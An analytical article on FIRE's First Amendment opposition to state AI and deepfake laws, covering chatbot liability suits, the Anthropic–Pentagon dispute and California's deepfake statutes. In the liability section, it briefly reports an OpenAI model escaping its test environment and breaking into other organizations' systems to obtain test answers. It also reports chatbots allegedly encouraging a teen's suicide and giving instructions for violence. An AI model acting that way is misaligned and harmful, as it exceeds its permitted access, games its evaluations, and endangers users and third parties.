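# FIRE's First Amendment opposition to state AI and deepfake laws

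## What FIRE is, what it argues and what its opponents argue

The Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE) is a US nonprofit that defends free speech through lawsuits, research and public campaigns. In recent years it has persistently criticized state laws on artificial intelligence (AI), including laws on deepfakes, which are realistic images, audio or video digitally made or altered to show a person saying or doing something they did not. FIRE holds that the First Amendment to the US Constitution, which forbids government to abridge the freedom of speech, protects speech made with AI just as it protects other speech. It wants states to enforce their existing laws on fraud, defamation and similar wrongs before they write new ones. Its opponents reply that those laws suit slower and more expensive kinds of deception than the ones AI makes possible.

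The historian Alan Charles Kors and the lawyer Harvey Silverglate founded FIRE in 1999 as the Foundation for Individual Rights in Education, to defend students and professors whom colleges had punished for their speech. In 2022 it took its present name and widened its work beyond the campus. Donations fund it, and conservative and libertarian foundations are prominent among its large donors. Greg Lukianoff, its president and chief executive, had worked there for 23 years by early 2024. In *Greg Lukianoff testimony before the House Judiciary Committee, February 6, 2024*, Lukianoff (2024) called the group nonpartisan and said it had represented people "across the political spectrum."

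Ari Cohn is FIRE's lead counsel for tech policy. He previously directed its Individual Rights Defense Program, according to *Ari Cohn*, a speaker profile from the Center for Assurance Research and Engineering. He returned to FIRE from TechFreedom, a Washington think tank that takes largely the same position on AI. John Coleman and Tyler Tone work on legislation at FIRE.

In disputes over AI, FIRE has so far limited itself to commenting on bills, testifying, and filing amicus briefs ("friend of the court" filings by a non-party). It filed such briefs in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a suit over a companion chatbot, and in a case brought by the AI company Anthropic. It has gone further against other internet laws. At the time of Lukianoff's testimony, it was itself in federal court challenging a New York law on hateful speech online and a Utah law requiring age checks for social media.

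### The legal rules

The First Amendment restricts governments, not private companies, but it applies to private lawsuits over speech because a court that awards damages is using state power. The Supreme Court settled that in *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964). The Free Speech Center's *How does the First Amendment govern liability for AI* applies to AI the reasoning that people who fear ruinous damages will withhold lawful speech as well as unlawful speech. Lawyers call this a chilling effect.

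How closely a court reviews a speech restriction depends mostly on what triggers the restriction. If a city bars all sound trucks after ten at night, the rule is content-neutral, since it concerns noise. If it bars only trucks that broadcast about elections, the rule is content-based, since it depends on what the speech says. If it bars only trucks that criticize the mayor, it discriminates by viewpoint, which courts almost never allow. A content-based law normally faces strict scrutiny, which most laws fail. The state must show a compelling interest, narrow tailoring, and no less restrictive way of getting the same result.

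Sunstein (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and the First Amendment*, treats these distinctions as essential for AI too. FIRE's general explainer, *Artificial intelligence, free speech, and the First Amendment*, is too broad in applying something like strict scrutiny to "any government restriction on the expressive use of AI." Courts review content-neutral rules less strictly, so a state that can write its AI law without reference to what the output says has a better chance of defending it than the explainer implies.

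The First Amendment has no general exception for false statements. Xavier Alvarez, a member of a California water board, falsely told a public meeting that he held the Medal of Honor, which was a crime under a federal statute. The Supreme Court struck down the statute in *United States v. Alvarez* (2012). Four justices applied a very demanding test and pointed to counterspeech, which means answering false speech with true speech. A public list of medal winners, they reasoned, would have exposed him. Two more justices agreed with the result but used a looser test that left more room for narrow laws against lies that do specific harm. It is therefore still open to argument how strictly courts should review laws against harmful falsehoods, including deepfake laws.

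The First Amendment does not protect some categories of speech. One is fraud, so a caller who imitates a grandson's voice to extract bail money is liable whether or not the caller used software. Another is defamation, a false statement of fact that damages someone's reputation, though a politician who sues must also prove that the speaker knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded the truth. In an example from FIRE's explainer, someone asks ChatGPT for a story in which Lukianoff burns down the FIRE office, then spreads it as true. That person is as liable as if they had written the story themselves. True threats, incitement to imminent lawless action and speech integral to a crime are also unprotected.

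The First Amendment also limits compelled speech, meaning speech that government forces someone to make. California required social media companies to publish and report information about how they moderate content, and in *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024) a federal appeals court found the requirement probably unconstitutional. FIRE had filed an amicus brief supporting X Corp. Commercial speech gets less protection, and FIRE's *Wave of state-level AI bills raise First Amendment problems* concedes that government may require sellers to disclose plain, uncontroversial facts to prevent deception, such as the country of origin on meat labels.

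The First Amendment protects the choice of what to publish. *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) concerned Florida and Texas laws that restricted how platforms moderate posts. The Supreme Court sent both cases back to the lower courts, but the majority explained that a platform engages in expression when it selects and arranges other people's posts in a feed. In the TechFreedom paper *Why the First Amendment Protects Artificial Intelligence*, Barthold (2026) extends this idea to an AI company's choices of training data, alignment objectives and guardrails. Barthold also relies on the right to receive information, under which readers have their own First Amendment claim, whatever the source of the words.

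FIRE's last argument relies on Section 230, a 1996 federal law that bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher of content that someone else supplied. If a user defames a neighbor on Facebook, the neighbor can sue the user but generally not Facebook. FIRE suggests that an AI developer "may be able to claim immunity" too, since the output depends on a user's prompt. This is one of its weaker arguments, because the model composes the response to that prompt, and Section 230 does not protect a company from liability for content it helped create. Ashkhen Kazaryan of the Future of Free Speech, a think tank whose views are close to FIRE's on most of these questions, accepts that platforms may have to answer for what their own AI tools generate. The claim also conflicts with the argument from *Moody*. The more a chatbot's answer expresses its developer's editorial choices, the harder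 it is to call that answer someone else's content. A federal appeals court used that reasoning against TikTok in *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), a case about its recommendation algorithm.

### No exception for AI

FIRE starts from history, arguing that courts did best when they refused the demands for special rules that came with the printing press, film, radio and the internet. It usually cites *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), in which the Supreme Court struck down a California law against selling violent video games to minors. Justice Antonin Scalia wrote in the opinion that the basic principles of free speech do not vary when a new medium appears. In *Speech Technologies Change, But Robust First Amendment Principles Must Not*, from the American Enterprise Institute, Calvert (2026) still treats the opinion as the main barrier against weaker protection for new media.

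In a statement before the 2025 legislative sessions, FIRE (2025) wrote that liability "properly falls on the perpetrator," not on the communicative tools the perpetrator uses. A forger, for example, is guilty of forgery whether the tool is a pen or an image generator. FIRE says that rights belong to people, not technologies. It considers AI models relevant to the First Amendment because people build them and use them to express themselves and to learn. FIRE leaves aside uses of AI that express nothing, such as driving a car or scoring job applications, though the slogan "no AI exception" tends to hide this limit.

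FIRE's demand that states use existing law first is both policy advice and a constitutional argument. The policy claim is that a new statute adds confusion and will soon be out of date. The constitutional argument is stronger, because courts applying strict scrutiny consider whether the state had a less restrictive means, and a working defamation or fraud law looks like one. But if the older law cannot stop the harm in practice, it is not an alternative, and the court has to go on to consider whether the new law is narrow enough.

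FIRE also distrusts the officials who would enforce new rules. In July 2025 Andrew Bailey, then attorney general of Missouri, wrote to OpenAI threatening an investigation after ChatGPT ranked Donald Trump last among recent presidents on antisemitism. Bailey called the ranking a misrepresentation to consumers. No lawsuit followed. FIRE's *Why we shouldn’t let the government hit mute on AI speech* describes the letter as an attempt to turn consumer protection law into censorship, and proposes a statute, the SMART Act, that would require federal officials to disclose their communications with online services about content moderation. The episode is good evidence that officials will pressure AI companies over political answers. But it also complicates the case for relying on existing law, because Bailey threatened to use existing law. FIRE would presumably reply that the First Amendment limits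 old statutes as well as new ones. That is right, but it also means that a statute's age matters less than FIRE's slogan suggests.

### The case for laws aimed at AI

Defenders of AI-specific law seldom deny that speech made with AI can be protected. They argue that the technology changes the facts on which the old balance was based. People have long discounted written rumor, but a recording used to count as strong proof that something happened, and a convincing deepfake benefits from that trust. Making one used to require a studio and now requires a cheap subscription at most, so far more people could misuse the technology. A single person can also produce many versions aimed at many victims, and copies spread within hours.

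A defamation suit, by contrast, takes months or years. The victim must first identify who made the fake, and that person may be anonymous, abroad or without money. The law professors Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron described these obstacles in an early and influential 2019 article on deepfakes, although they too rejected a flat ban. Even a victim who wins may gain little, because damages paid after an election do not change the result and a judgment does not remove an intimate image from strangers' phones. On this view, a state needs something that works earlier, such as a duty to label, a quick order to take material down, or a duty on the developer to build in safeguards.

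This objection has some force, because FIRE's argument is weakest on whether the older remedies work. But it does not show that any particular statute is narrow enough. The speed of an early remedy makes it dangerous, because a judge or a platform must act before anyone has properly established whether the video is false, harmful or a joke. FIRE expects politicians to exploit this. It argues that candidates could use election deepfake laws to file complaints against any campaign material they disliked, and so make criticism too expensive.

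Not all critics of FIRE's side want sweeping regulation. At a September briefing held by the Congressional Internet Caucus Academy (2026), Megan Iorio, senior counsel at the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a privacy group, said that "there's no extreme answer." Iorio agreed that the largest First Amendment danger here comes from officials who want to control what information and viewpoints people encounter. She also agreed that some of what developers do is expressive, though not all of it is. Much of the disagreement is about the part that isn't.

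### AI and the search for knowledge

FIRE's interest in AI goes beyond memes and campaign videos. Lukianoff's 2024 testimony to a House subcommittee on the "weaponization" of the federal government was mainly about how people produce knowledge. He described this as a process of endless, decentralized testing, in which even wrongheaded expression has value because it gives people something to test. He said AI could speed up that process. He told the members that the "most chilling threat" was regulatory overreach, which might let a small number of Americans decide, in the name of "safety" or "alignment," which ideas and questions are permitted for everyone else. He feared that heavy regulation would leave the field to a few favored companies, whose models would then produce official facts that nobody could check against a rival model.

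Lukianoff testified in a partisan setting. The R Street Institute's *AI and Technologies of Freedom in the Age of “Weaponized” Government* describes Republicans accusing the Biden administration of intimidating tech companies and Democrats warning about Trump, and praises Lukianoff for looking beyond both parties' complaints. Representative Thomas Massie entered President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI into the record of the House Select Subcommittee on the Weaponization of the Federal Government, but Lukianoff's written testimony does not mention it. His one specific complaint about federal AI policy concerns government funding for tools to target speech, including "microaggressions." The rest is a prediction about where regulation leads, which he did not tie to any particular bill.

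Nico Perrino, FIRE's executive vice president, made a similar case in a 2024 Los Angeles Times opinion piece, *California and other states are rushing to regulate AI*. The Supreme Court held in 1969 that the Constitution protects a right to receive information, and Perrino argued that the tools for producing knowledge deserve the same protection as the knowledge itself. Perrino also cited an MIT researcher's report that AI had helped a laboratory discover 44% more compounds. MIT said in 2025 that it had no confidence in the paper's data, though Perrino's legal argument does not depend on that study.

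FIRE's years of work on campus explain some of its alarm. Lukianoff told Congress that rules against hate speech had led colleges to punish people for merely reading about racism, and he compared this with AI programs that refuse to answer questions on forbidden topics. FIRE makes the same comparison when it opposes broad state bills on "algorithmic discrimination", arguing that developers who fear liability will suppress whatever might offend, as worried college administrators do.

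Yet under FIRE's theory, a refusal that the company itself chooses is a protected editorial decision that the government may not forbid. Anyone who dislikes it has to criticize it or build an alternative. FIRE has put some money into building. In May 2025, FIRE and the Cosmos Institute, a nonprofit that funds work on AI and human autonomy, announced $1 million in grants, part cash and part computing credits, for open-source projects on what they call truth-seeking AI (FIRE, 2025). Most awards run from $1,000 to $10,000, and winners have 90 days to produce a working prototype.

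The projects listed in the Cosmos Institute's *Introducing the First Cohort of AI x Truth-Seeking Grant Winners* (2025) include a tool that looks for gaps in an argument and suggests repairs, a study of how chatbots score on political orientation tests, and TruthLens, which compares the outputs of different models to detect censorship. A second round added 24 builders. The Cosmos Institute's *Announcing 80 new Cosmos grantees* describes the 2026 round, in which 33 projects won awards in the track that FIRE supports. One of them, the Free Speech Ledger, will keep a signed record of how AI models treat lawful but contested speech.

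## Whether AI output is protected speech

FIRE made its fullest argument that AI output is speech in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a lawsuit over a boy's suicide. Sewell Setzer III had become deeply attached to chatbots on Character.AI, including one that played a character from the television series *Game of Thrones*. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its founders and Google in October 2024. As Duffy reported in *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms*, she alleged that the service lacked proper safeguards, drew her son away from his family, and responded inadequately when he wrote about harming himself. A chatbot had encouraged him to "come home" to it moments before he died.

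Character Technologies asked the federal court in Orlando to dismiss the case, arguing that the First Amendment protected its users' right to receive the chatbots' words. Judge Anne Conway refused in May 2025, writing that she was "not prepared to hold" that the output of the large language model (LLM) behind the company's chatbots was speech. The company had compared chatbots to video games, which the First Amendment protects, but in her view it had not explained why "words strung together by an LLM" were speech. Her decision was narrower than a ruling that AI output is not speech, though FIRE sometimes writes as if the two were the same.

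### Whose speech it would be

A chatbot has no constitutional rights, and FIRE says it knows of no litigant who has claimed otherwise. The right must therefore belong to someone else. In its proposed brief in *Garcia*, FIRE (2025) named the user and the developer, without taking a firm position on which matters more. Character Technologies and some of FIRE's allies emphasize the listener more.

The user's First Amendment claim depends on how much of the expression came from the user. Someone who prompts an image generator for a cartoon of the governor, revises it five times and posts it has spoken, and it is hard to see why the software should matter. FIRE's extension of this reasoning to ordinary chatbot conversations, on the ground that the answer depends on what the user asked for, is less convincing. Peter Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston, argued in *AI Outputs Are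 Not Protected Speech* (2024) that a chatbot's answer is no more the asker's speech than a human's answer would be. If someone asks a librarian about the Civil War, the answer is the librarian's speech. FIRE has a stronger argument about role-play, where the user writes half the scene.

The developer's claim depends on a link between the choices made in training and the model's output. FIRE argues that developers select the training material, reward some answers over others, and fine-tune the model until it produces the kind of output they want. It relies on *Hurley* (1995), in which the Supreme Court let the organizers of a Boston parade exclude a group whose message they did not want to carry. FIRE says that choosing what a model learns affects its output in the same way that choosing who marches affects a parade's message.

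Salib answers that developers build these systems to be able to say almost anything, including things nobody at the company has thought of or would endorse. Parents shape a child too, but the child's remarks are not the parents' expression. Conway relied on a similar doubt that Justice Amy Coney Barrett raised in her separate opinion in *Moody*. Barrett thought the First Amendment would protect an algorithm that carried out a platform's own rules about hateful posts, but she wondered whether the answer might change if the platform let an AI tool determine what was hateful.

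FIRE correctly replies that Barrett wrote only for herself, about facts that were not before the Court, and said only that the answer "might" differ. But FIRE goes too far when it says that the two situations do not differ in any way that matters because people train the AI tool as well. A developer who trains a model never to explain how to build a bomb has made a choice that the model's refusal carries out, but that developer has not chosen the particular sentence that a role-playing character sends to a teenager. *Hurley* helps FIRE a little, because the Court said that speakers keep their protection even if they combine many voices without editing them into one exact message, but the parade's organizers in that case knew which groups were marching.

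The listener's claim does not depend on the speaker having rights, so Barthold puts it first. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Post Office held back a Chinese magazine until the American addressee returned a card asking for it. The Supreme Court struck down that requirement because it burdened the reader, without relying on any rights of the Chinese publisher. In *Smith v. California* (1959), the Court overturned a Los Angeles bookseller's conviction for possessing an obscene book. It reasoned that booksellers who were liable for everything on their shelves would stock fewer books, leaving the public with less to read. Barthold argues that developers who were liable for every output would cut back in the same way.

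This seems to me the best argument on FIRE's side for protecting ordinary chatbot answers, because it explains what readers lose when the state restricts those answers, even if no human chose the words. It doesn't settle the matter, since humans wrote both the Chinese magazine and the bookseller's stock.

Salib accepts that AI output gets some weaker First Amendment protection, the kind given to activities and tools that help people speak and listen. In practice, then, he and FIRE disagree mostly about how strictly courts should review a law. FIRE warns that without protection, the government could forbid models from criticizing officials or make them erase the Tuskegee Airmen, the Black American pilots of the Second World War, from their answers. But a court could still strike down both measures for viewpoint discrimination under the weaker protection.

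FIRE also argues that if a chatbot's output is not speech, it cannot defame anyone, yet people have sued OpenAI and Meta over false claims that chatbots generated about them. This is a good argument against treating the text as meaningless, but it doesn't establish whose speech the text is. FIRE cites the 2024 ruling against a California deepfake law as a sign that courts already treat AI output as speech. That ruling doesn't establish whose speech the output is either, because the case involved a person who made and posted videos, and the user's right was enough.

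### How *Garcia* ended

Conway's order did not end the case, so Character Technologies had no automatic right to appeal. As FIRE's *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* explains, a federal judge can permit an early appeal on a debatable legal question if the answer might significantly speed up the case. The company asked for permission, and on June 23, 2025, FIRE submitted its proposed brief in support, signed by Ari Cohn. FIRE argued that early rulings about a new technology tend to last. It cited *Zeran v. America Online* (1997), in which a federal appeals court gave Section 230 a broad reading that hundreds of courts then followed.

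Conway never considered the brief. She denied four requests to file amicus briefs because she found them unhelpful to her decision, according to Mealey's *Judge Won’t Consider Amicus Briefs In Deciding AI Speech Appeal Certification* (2025). Later in July she also refused the early appeal. FIRE had called the issue one of "pure, abstract law," but Conway said that the appeals court would have to analyze Garcia's factual allegations and that the case would go on even if the court reversed her, as MLex reported in *Character.AI, Google denied immediate appeal in US teen suicide case* (2025). Her view of the facts is reasonable, since a court would have to establish what the user and the developer each contributed if protection depends on it.

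In January 2026 the defendants settled *Garcia* and four other cases, in New York, Colorado and Texas, on terms they did not immediately disclose. No appeals court had ruled on the speech question. Conway, a trial judge, declined to decide it, and her order binds no other court, so it has far less influence than *Zeran*.

### Liability for harmful advice

In an August 2026 article for the Free Speech Center, FIRE's Tyler Tone cites one tracker's count of nearly 100 ongoing liability cases against AI developers nationwide. He thinks private lawsuits may restrict chatbots more than any statute. He begins with two people who went looking for mushrooms in 1988 with *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms*, ate some that the book described as safe, and both needed liver transplants.

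The plaintiffs in *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991) sued a book's publisher and lost. They claimed product liability, under which a manufacturer pays for injuries from a defective product even if it was careful. The court held that this covers defects in the physical book but not the ideas in it. They also claimed negligence, which requires that the defendant owed them a duty of care. The court found that a publisher has no duty to check an author's facts, because such a duty would discourage people from publishing on anything risky, including cutting trees and keeping bees. Other courts have rejected suits that blamed suicides on Dungeons & Dragons, an Ozzy Osbourne song and a Netflix series.

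Tone would treat a chatbot that misidentifies a mushroom like the mushroom book in *Winter*. Developers can't check every answer in advance, and if they had to pay for every error, they would make their models avoid whole subjects, many of them useful. I think he is right about a chatbot that summarizes what field guides say. His argument is weaker if the user uploads a photograph and asks whether to eat the mushroom in it. The publisher in *Winter* had neither written nor edited the book, which addressed no one in particular, whereas the developer built the system that composed an answer for this user. The *Winter* court also made an exception for aeronautical charts, which it compared to a compass, and suggested that software might be a product too if it fails to do what it was designed to do, which seems to describe an app that misidentifies mushrooms.

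Conway drew a comparable line in *Garcia*, letting the product claims proceed where they concerned defects in the app, not the ideas expressed in it. That line is hard to apply because most complaints about a chatbot are partly about what it said. In the Netflix case, the family blamed the recommendation algorithm, but the court said that "without the content, there would be no claim." One could say the same about much of Garcia's suit, though not about a missing age check.

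Tone also compares AI output to advice from a stranger. In *Yania v. Bigan* (1959), a coal operator taunted a visitor into jumping into a water-filled trench, where he drowned. The Pennsylvania Supreme Court found no liability, reasoning that an adult in full possession of his faculties can decide for himself how to respond to a taunt. That reasoning may apply to the 55-year-old pastor who blames ChatGPT's medical advice for a blood clot in his lung, but it does not apply to children, whose deaths made these lawsuits famous.

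FIRE's arguments about developers are also in tension. In *Garcia*, it wrote that training teaches a model to construct "the outputs that the developer intends." Tone, arguing against liability, stresses that a developer cannot foresee what its model will tell a particular user. FIRE could reconcile the two through *Smith v. California*, under which a bookseller is protected without having read every book. But the protection would then come from the reader's interest, and the claim that each answer is the developer's own expression would add little to the argument.

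Tone concedes that some cases are harder. If a stranger hears that someone plans to rob a particular bank and coaches them through it, the First Amendment is no defense. A father suing Google alleges that its Gemini model similarly gave his son instructions for violence, tied to real companies and coordinates, before the son killed himself. Tone thinks such plaintiffs would still struggle to prove that the developer owed a duty, although repeated warnings to the developer would strengthen their case. He is more willing to allow liability for what AI agents do. During an internal test, an OpenAI model escaped its test environment and broke into other organizations' systems to find the answers to the test. Tone says ordinary tort law can deal with that because a break-in is an action. The same model may also write essays, so courts will have to decide in each case whether a claim is about its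 words or its acts.

Section 230 gives developers little protection in most of these suits, because the model composes the answers and the statute counts anyone responsible even "in part" for creating information as its provider. Ron Wyden and Chris Cox, who wrote the law, said in 2023 that it does not cover generative AI. FIRE's *Garcia* brief mentions the statute only as history. Immunity is more plausible if a chatbot only reproduces a passage from somebody's website.

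A developer can still win under ordinary law if the First Amendment doesn't protect AI output. The radio host Mark Walters sued OpenAI for defamation after a journalist using ChatGPT received a false statement that Walters had been accused of embezzlement. A Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in May 2025, in part because the journalist had not believed the claim. The ruling supports FIRE's view that courts can apply existing law to AI, but it won't reassure people who doubt that existing law helps victims.

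### Government pressure on models

FIRE's theory is stronger when an official objects to a particular opinion. In his letter to OpenAI, Missouri's Andrew Bailey called ChatGPT's ranking of Trump on antisemitism "objectively" wrong. His evidence included Trump's Jewish relatives and Trump's decision to move the US embassy to Jerusalem. Those are reasons to disagree with the ranking, but they don't make it a false statement of fact. FIRE points out that Bailey had represented Missouri in *Murthy v. Missouri*, where he argued that the Biden administration violated the First Amendment by pressing social media companies to remove posts about COVID-19. FIRE says that if courts decide AI output has no protection, officials could dictate the answers instead of pressuring companies.

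The federal government has also used its position as a customer to influence AI output. In July 2025 President Trump signed an executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, that requires agencies to buy only LLMs that are truth-seeking and ideologically neutral. It names diversity, equity and inclusion as an ideology to exclude. The order is harder to challenge than a law on chatbot answers would be, because it does not regulate models sold to the public and a buyer may normally specify what it wants. But the Supreme Court held in *Umbehr* (1996) that government may not end a contract to punish the contractor's speech. A company that sells one model to everybody might also change it for everybody to keep its federal customers.

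### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon centers on the difference between choosing a supplier and punishing a speaker. Defense agencies had used Anthropic's model, Claude, under terms that ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In fall 2025 the Pentagon demanded permission for "all lawful uses." Anthropic refused to give up the two limits, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said so publicly on February 26, 2026. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that the company was a supply-chain risk and that military contractors could not do business with it.

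Anthropic sued in California and, under a separate statute, in the federal appeals court in Washington. FIRE, working with outside lawyers, supported Anthropic as an amicus in both courts. *Breaking Down Amicus Briefs in Anthropic's Fight with the Pentagon* (Lima-Strong and Hendrix, 2026) describes a brief that FIRE had joined in the California case by March. In June, FIRE (2026) filed another brief in that case with the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), the Cato Institute and two other groups. The groups argued that Claude's design is expression because Anthropic trains the model on a written set of principles and adds a usage policy that reflects the same values. They said a demand to remove the limits would therefore compel Anthropic to speak against its own views. They also argued that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for criticizing it in public.

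The design argument does not fit the facts well. In the California case, Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) that the policy covering the Pentagon's work was purely contractual. Anthropic had no technical means to enforce it, so dropping the two limits would not necessarily have changed anything Claude wrote. One of the limits also concerned weapons, and launching a missile is the kind of non-expressive use that FIRE elsewhere excludes from its First Amendment argument.

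The retaliation argument had much better evidence. Hegseth had denounced Anthropic's "sanctimonious rhetoric," and in its memo justifying the designation, the Pentagon complained of the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press." The government replied that "no speech or expressive conduct is at issue" and that it would have seen the same risk if Anthropic had refused in silence. At a hearing in July, its lawyers also stressed that AI models are "enormous and opaque," according to Michigan Public's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026).

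On August 27 Lin ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic. She identified Amodei's part in a public debate about AI safety as the protected speech. She noted that the same limits had been in place for two years while the Pentagon praised Anthropic and gave it a high security clearance. She wrote that the Pentagon could pick another supplier but could not impose a government-wide ban and a boycott by contractors. She did not rule on Anthropic's separate claims of content and viewpoint discrimination. EFF acknowledged in *Judge Rules DoD Unlawfully Retaliated Against Anthropic* (2026) that Lin had left open whether a company's choices about the use of its technology are themselves protected speech.

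Four weeks later, the D.C. Circuit ruled the other way, two to one, in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas agreed that the First Amendment protects Anthropic's advocacy and that the exclusion harmed the company, but he found that Anthropic was excluded because it refused a contract term, not because of its advocacy. Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety since its founding, and the Pentagon still gave it a contract worth up to $200 million in July 2025. Judge Karen Henderson dissented because she thought the statute did not authorize the exclusion. She did not reach the First Amendment question, according to Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026).

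The two courts reviewed different measures, and Lin's case included the much broader ones. But they also drew opposite conclusions from the same few days in February. The timing cannot settle which is right, because Amodei refused the term and criticized the Pentagon's position in the same public statement. I find Lin's reading more persuasive, mainly because the Pentagon's memo lists Anthropic's conduct in the press as a reason for distrust. The outcome matters less to FIRE's wider theory than it seems, because neither retaliation ruling depended on whether Claude's output is speech. Katsas counted the restrictions that Anthropic trains into Claude, which FIRE calls expression, as evidence of a security risk.

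Anthropic asked the full appeals court on October 13 to rehear the case, arguing that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. The full court had not acted on the request by November 20. That day, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it would probably agree, because it has reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018. Even if it rehears the case, the judges could follow Henderson and decide it on the statute alone.

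## Whether states may restrict deepfakes

In July 2024 Christopher Kohls, who makes political videos as "Mr Reagan," posted a mock campaign ad for Vice President Kamala Harris. An AI imitation of her voice called her "a deep state puppet" and boasted of hiding her incompetence. Kohls put the word "parody" in the title. Elon Musk shared the video the same day without that word, and it passed 100 million views. California Governor Gavin Newsom said the video "should be illegal" and promised to sign a bill banning such videos. He signed two such bills on September 17. Kohls sued within minutes, according to *Kohls v. Bonta* (2024), a case page by Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute, which represents him.

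### California's two laws

Assembly Bill 2839 (AB 2839) banned people from sharing election material containing realistic fakes that were reasonably likely to harm a candidate's reputation or electoral prospects, or to undermine confidence in an election's outcome. The ban began 120 days before an election and, for some material, continued for 60 days afterward. Anyone who received such a fake could sue for damages. Satirists could publish fakes if they labeled them as manipulated.

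AB 2655 applied to platforms with at least a million California users. Alliance Defending Freedom's *Answering Brief of Appellees Rumble Inc., Rumble Canada Inc., The Babylon Bee* (2026), written for the law's challengers, describes how it worked. When a resident reported a suspected fake, the platform had 36 hours to respond. If the fake met the definition and fell within the 120 days before an election, the platform had to remove it within 72 hours of the report, then find and remove copies. Outside that window, the platform had to label the fake instead. These duties applied only if the platform knew, or recklessly disregarded, that the material qualified. Candidates, officials and public prosecutors could ask a court to enforce them. AB 2655 exempted satire without requiring a label, but did not define satire.

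John Mendez, a federal judge in Sacramento, blocked AB 2839 with a preliminary injunction on October 2, 2024. He said most of the law "acts as a hammer instead of a scalpel" (Associated Press, 2024). California did not appeal. The satirical site The Babylon Bee was among those that joined the challenge.

Mendez issued his final ruling on AB 2839 on August 29, 2025, in *Kohls v. Bonta*, in the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California. He wrote that the law discriminated by viewpoint because it punished only deepfakes that hurt a candidate, not those that helped one. It went further than defamation law because it required only a likelihood of harm and allowed people who had suffered no harm to sue. He accepted that California had a compelling interest in protecting elections from deepfakes, but found that the state had not shown why milder measures would fail. The measures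 he listed included existing privacy and defamation law, fact-checking, and a narrower ban on false statements about when and where to vote. Mendez also said that the label required on satire, which could fill the whole screen, "would kill the joke."

The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) had urged Mendez to examine the law's uses one at a time. Its *Brief of Amicus Curiae the Electronic Privacy Information Center* relied on *Moody*, under which a court should strike down a whole law only if its unconstitutional uses substantially outweigh the constitutional ones. EPIC argued that using a fake election official to announce the wrong voting day resembles the crime of impersonating an official, and that a fake endorsement resembles misappropriation, the legal wrong of using someone's name or likeness for one's own benefit. In 1941, an Oregon court let a man sue a business that had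 signed his name to a letter urging a veto.

Mendez answered that a law that singles out topics and viewpoints is defective in every use. EPIC's examples are still good, and Mendez comes close to conceding the point about voting days in his own list of alternatives. But those examples support a much shorter statute than California's. Protect Democracy's *Amicus Brief in Support of Neither Party* (2024) likewise argued that many political deepfakes are unprotected speech. FIRE would agree about the defamatory or fraudulent ones, and would add that older laws already cover them.

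Judge Mendez ruled against AB 2655 from the bench on August 5, 2025. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order and Final Judgment and Permanent Injunction as to AB 2655* (2025), issued on August 20, declared that Section 230 overrides the law and barred California from enforcing it against X and Rumble, the two platforms that had sued. Mendez did not decide the platforms' First Amendment claims. The Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute mistakenly says the court did not address AB 2655, and gives California's agreement not to enforce it as the reason.

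California later promised not to enforce AB 2655 against other platforms, including Facebook and YouTube. Under the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Stipulation and Order Regarding AB 2655 Enforcement* (2025), the promise ends if an appeals court vacates the judgment. California appealed only the AB 2655 ruling to the Ninth Circuit in September 2025.

### FIRE's brief in the Ninth Circuit

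FIRE joined the appeal as an amicus, filing the *Brief of Amici Curiae Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression and TechFreedom* (2026) on March 18. Ari Cohn signed the brief, which begins with Section 230. FIRE argues that deciding whether to take down a post is what publishers do, so a state that orders removal is treating the platform as a publisher.

California had replied that AB 2655 did not treat platforms as publishers because it gave them no discretion. FIRE called this "chutzpah," since the state would be avoiding Section 230 by taking away the choice that Section 230 protects. California also compared its law to a ban on bookstores knowingly selling child sexual abuse material. FIRE answered that such material is unprotected speech, whereas most political deepfakes are protected, and that courts have applied Section 230 even to state laws against illegal content.

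FIRE's Section 230 argument is much stronger here than its suggestion that AI developers have immunity, because users made and posted these videos. California's requirement that a platform know about the fake does not defeat the argument, since the court in *Zeran* rejected liability for a service that had received notice of false posts. But the argument protects platforms only from state law, and FIRE needs the First Amendment to defend Kohls if a state sues him directly.

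FIRE begins its constitutional argument by doubting that government has any legitimate interest in protecting voters from false campaign speech. It also says California offered only conjecture about the danger. Judge Mendez ruled for FIRE's side but disagreed with it on both points. He cited the January 2024 robocalls in which a fake Joe Biden voice told New Hampshire Democrats not to vote in their primary.

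The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) fined Steve Kramer, the consultant behind those calls, $6 million under existing caller ID rules, which supports FIRE's preference for older laws. A New Hampshire jury then acquitted Kramer of voter suppression and of impersonating a candidate, which supports the argument for new ones.

FIRE next argues that AB 2655 covers too much speech, and its best example is an ad in which a fake candidate speaks words that the real one wrote. In March 2026, Senate Republicans released such an ad about James Talarico, the Texas Democrat, using his own past statements. The video would appear to be an authentic record, show a candidate saying something he never said aloud, and probably hurt him. If Talarico were running in California, AB 2655 would therefore require a platform that received a report to remove the video in the 120 days before the election, even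 though every word was his. The exception for minor edits would not apply, because the whole performance is artificial.

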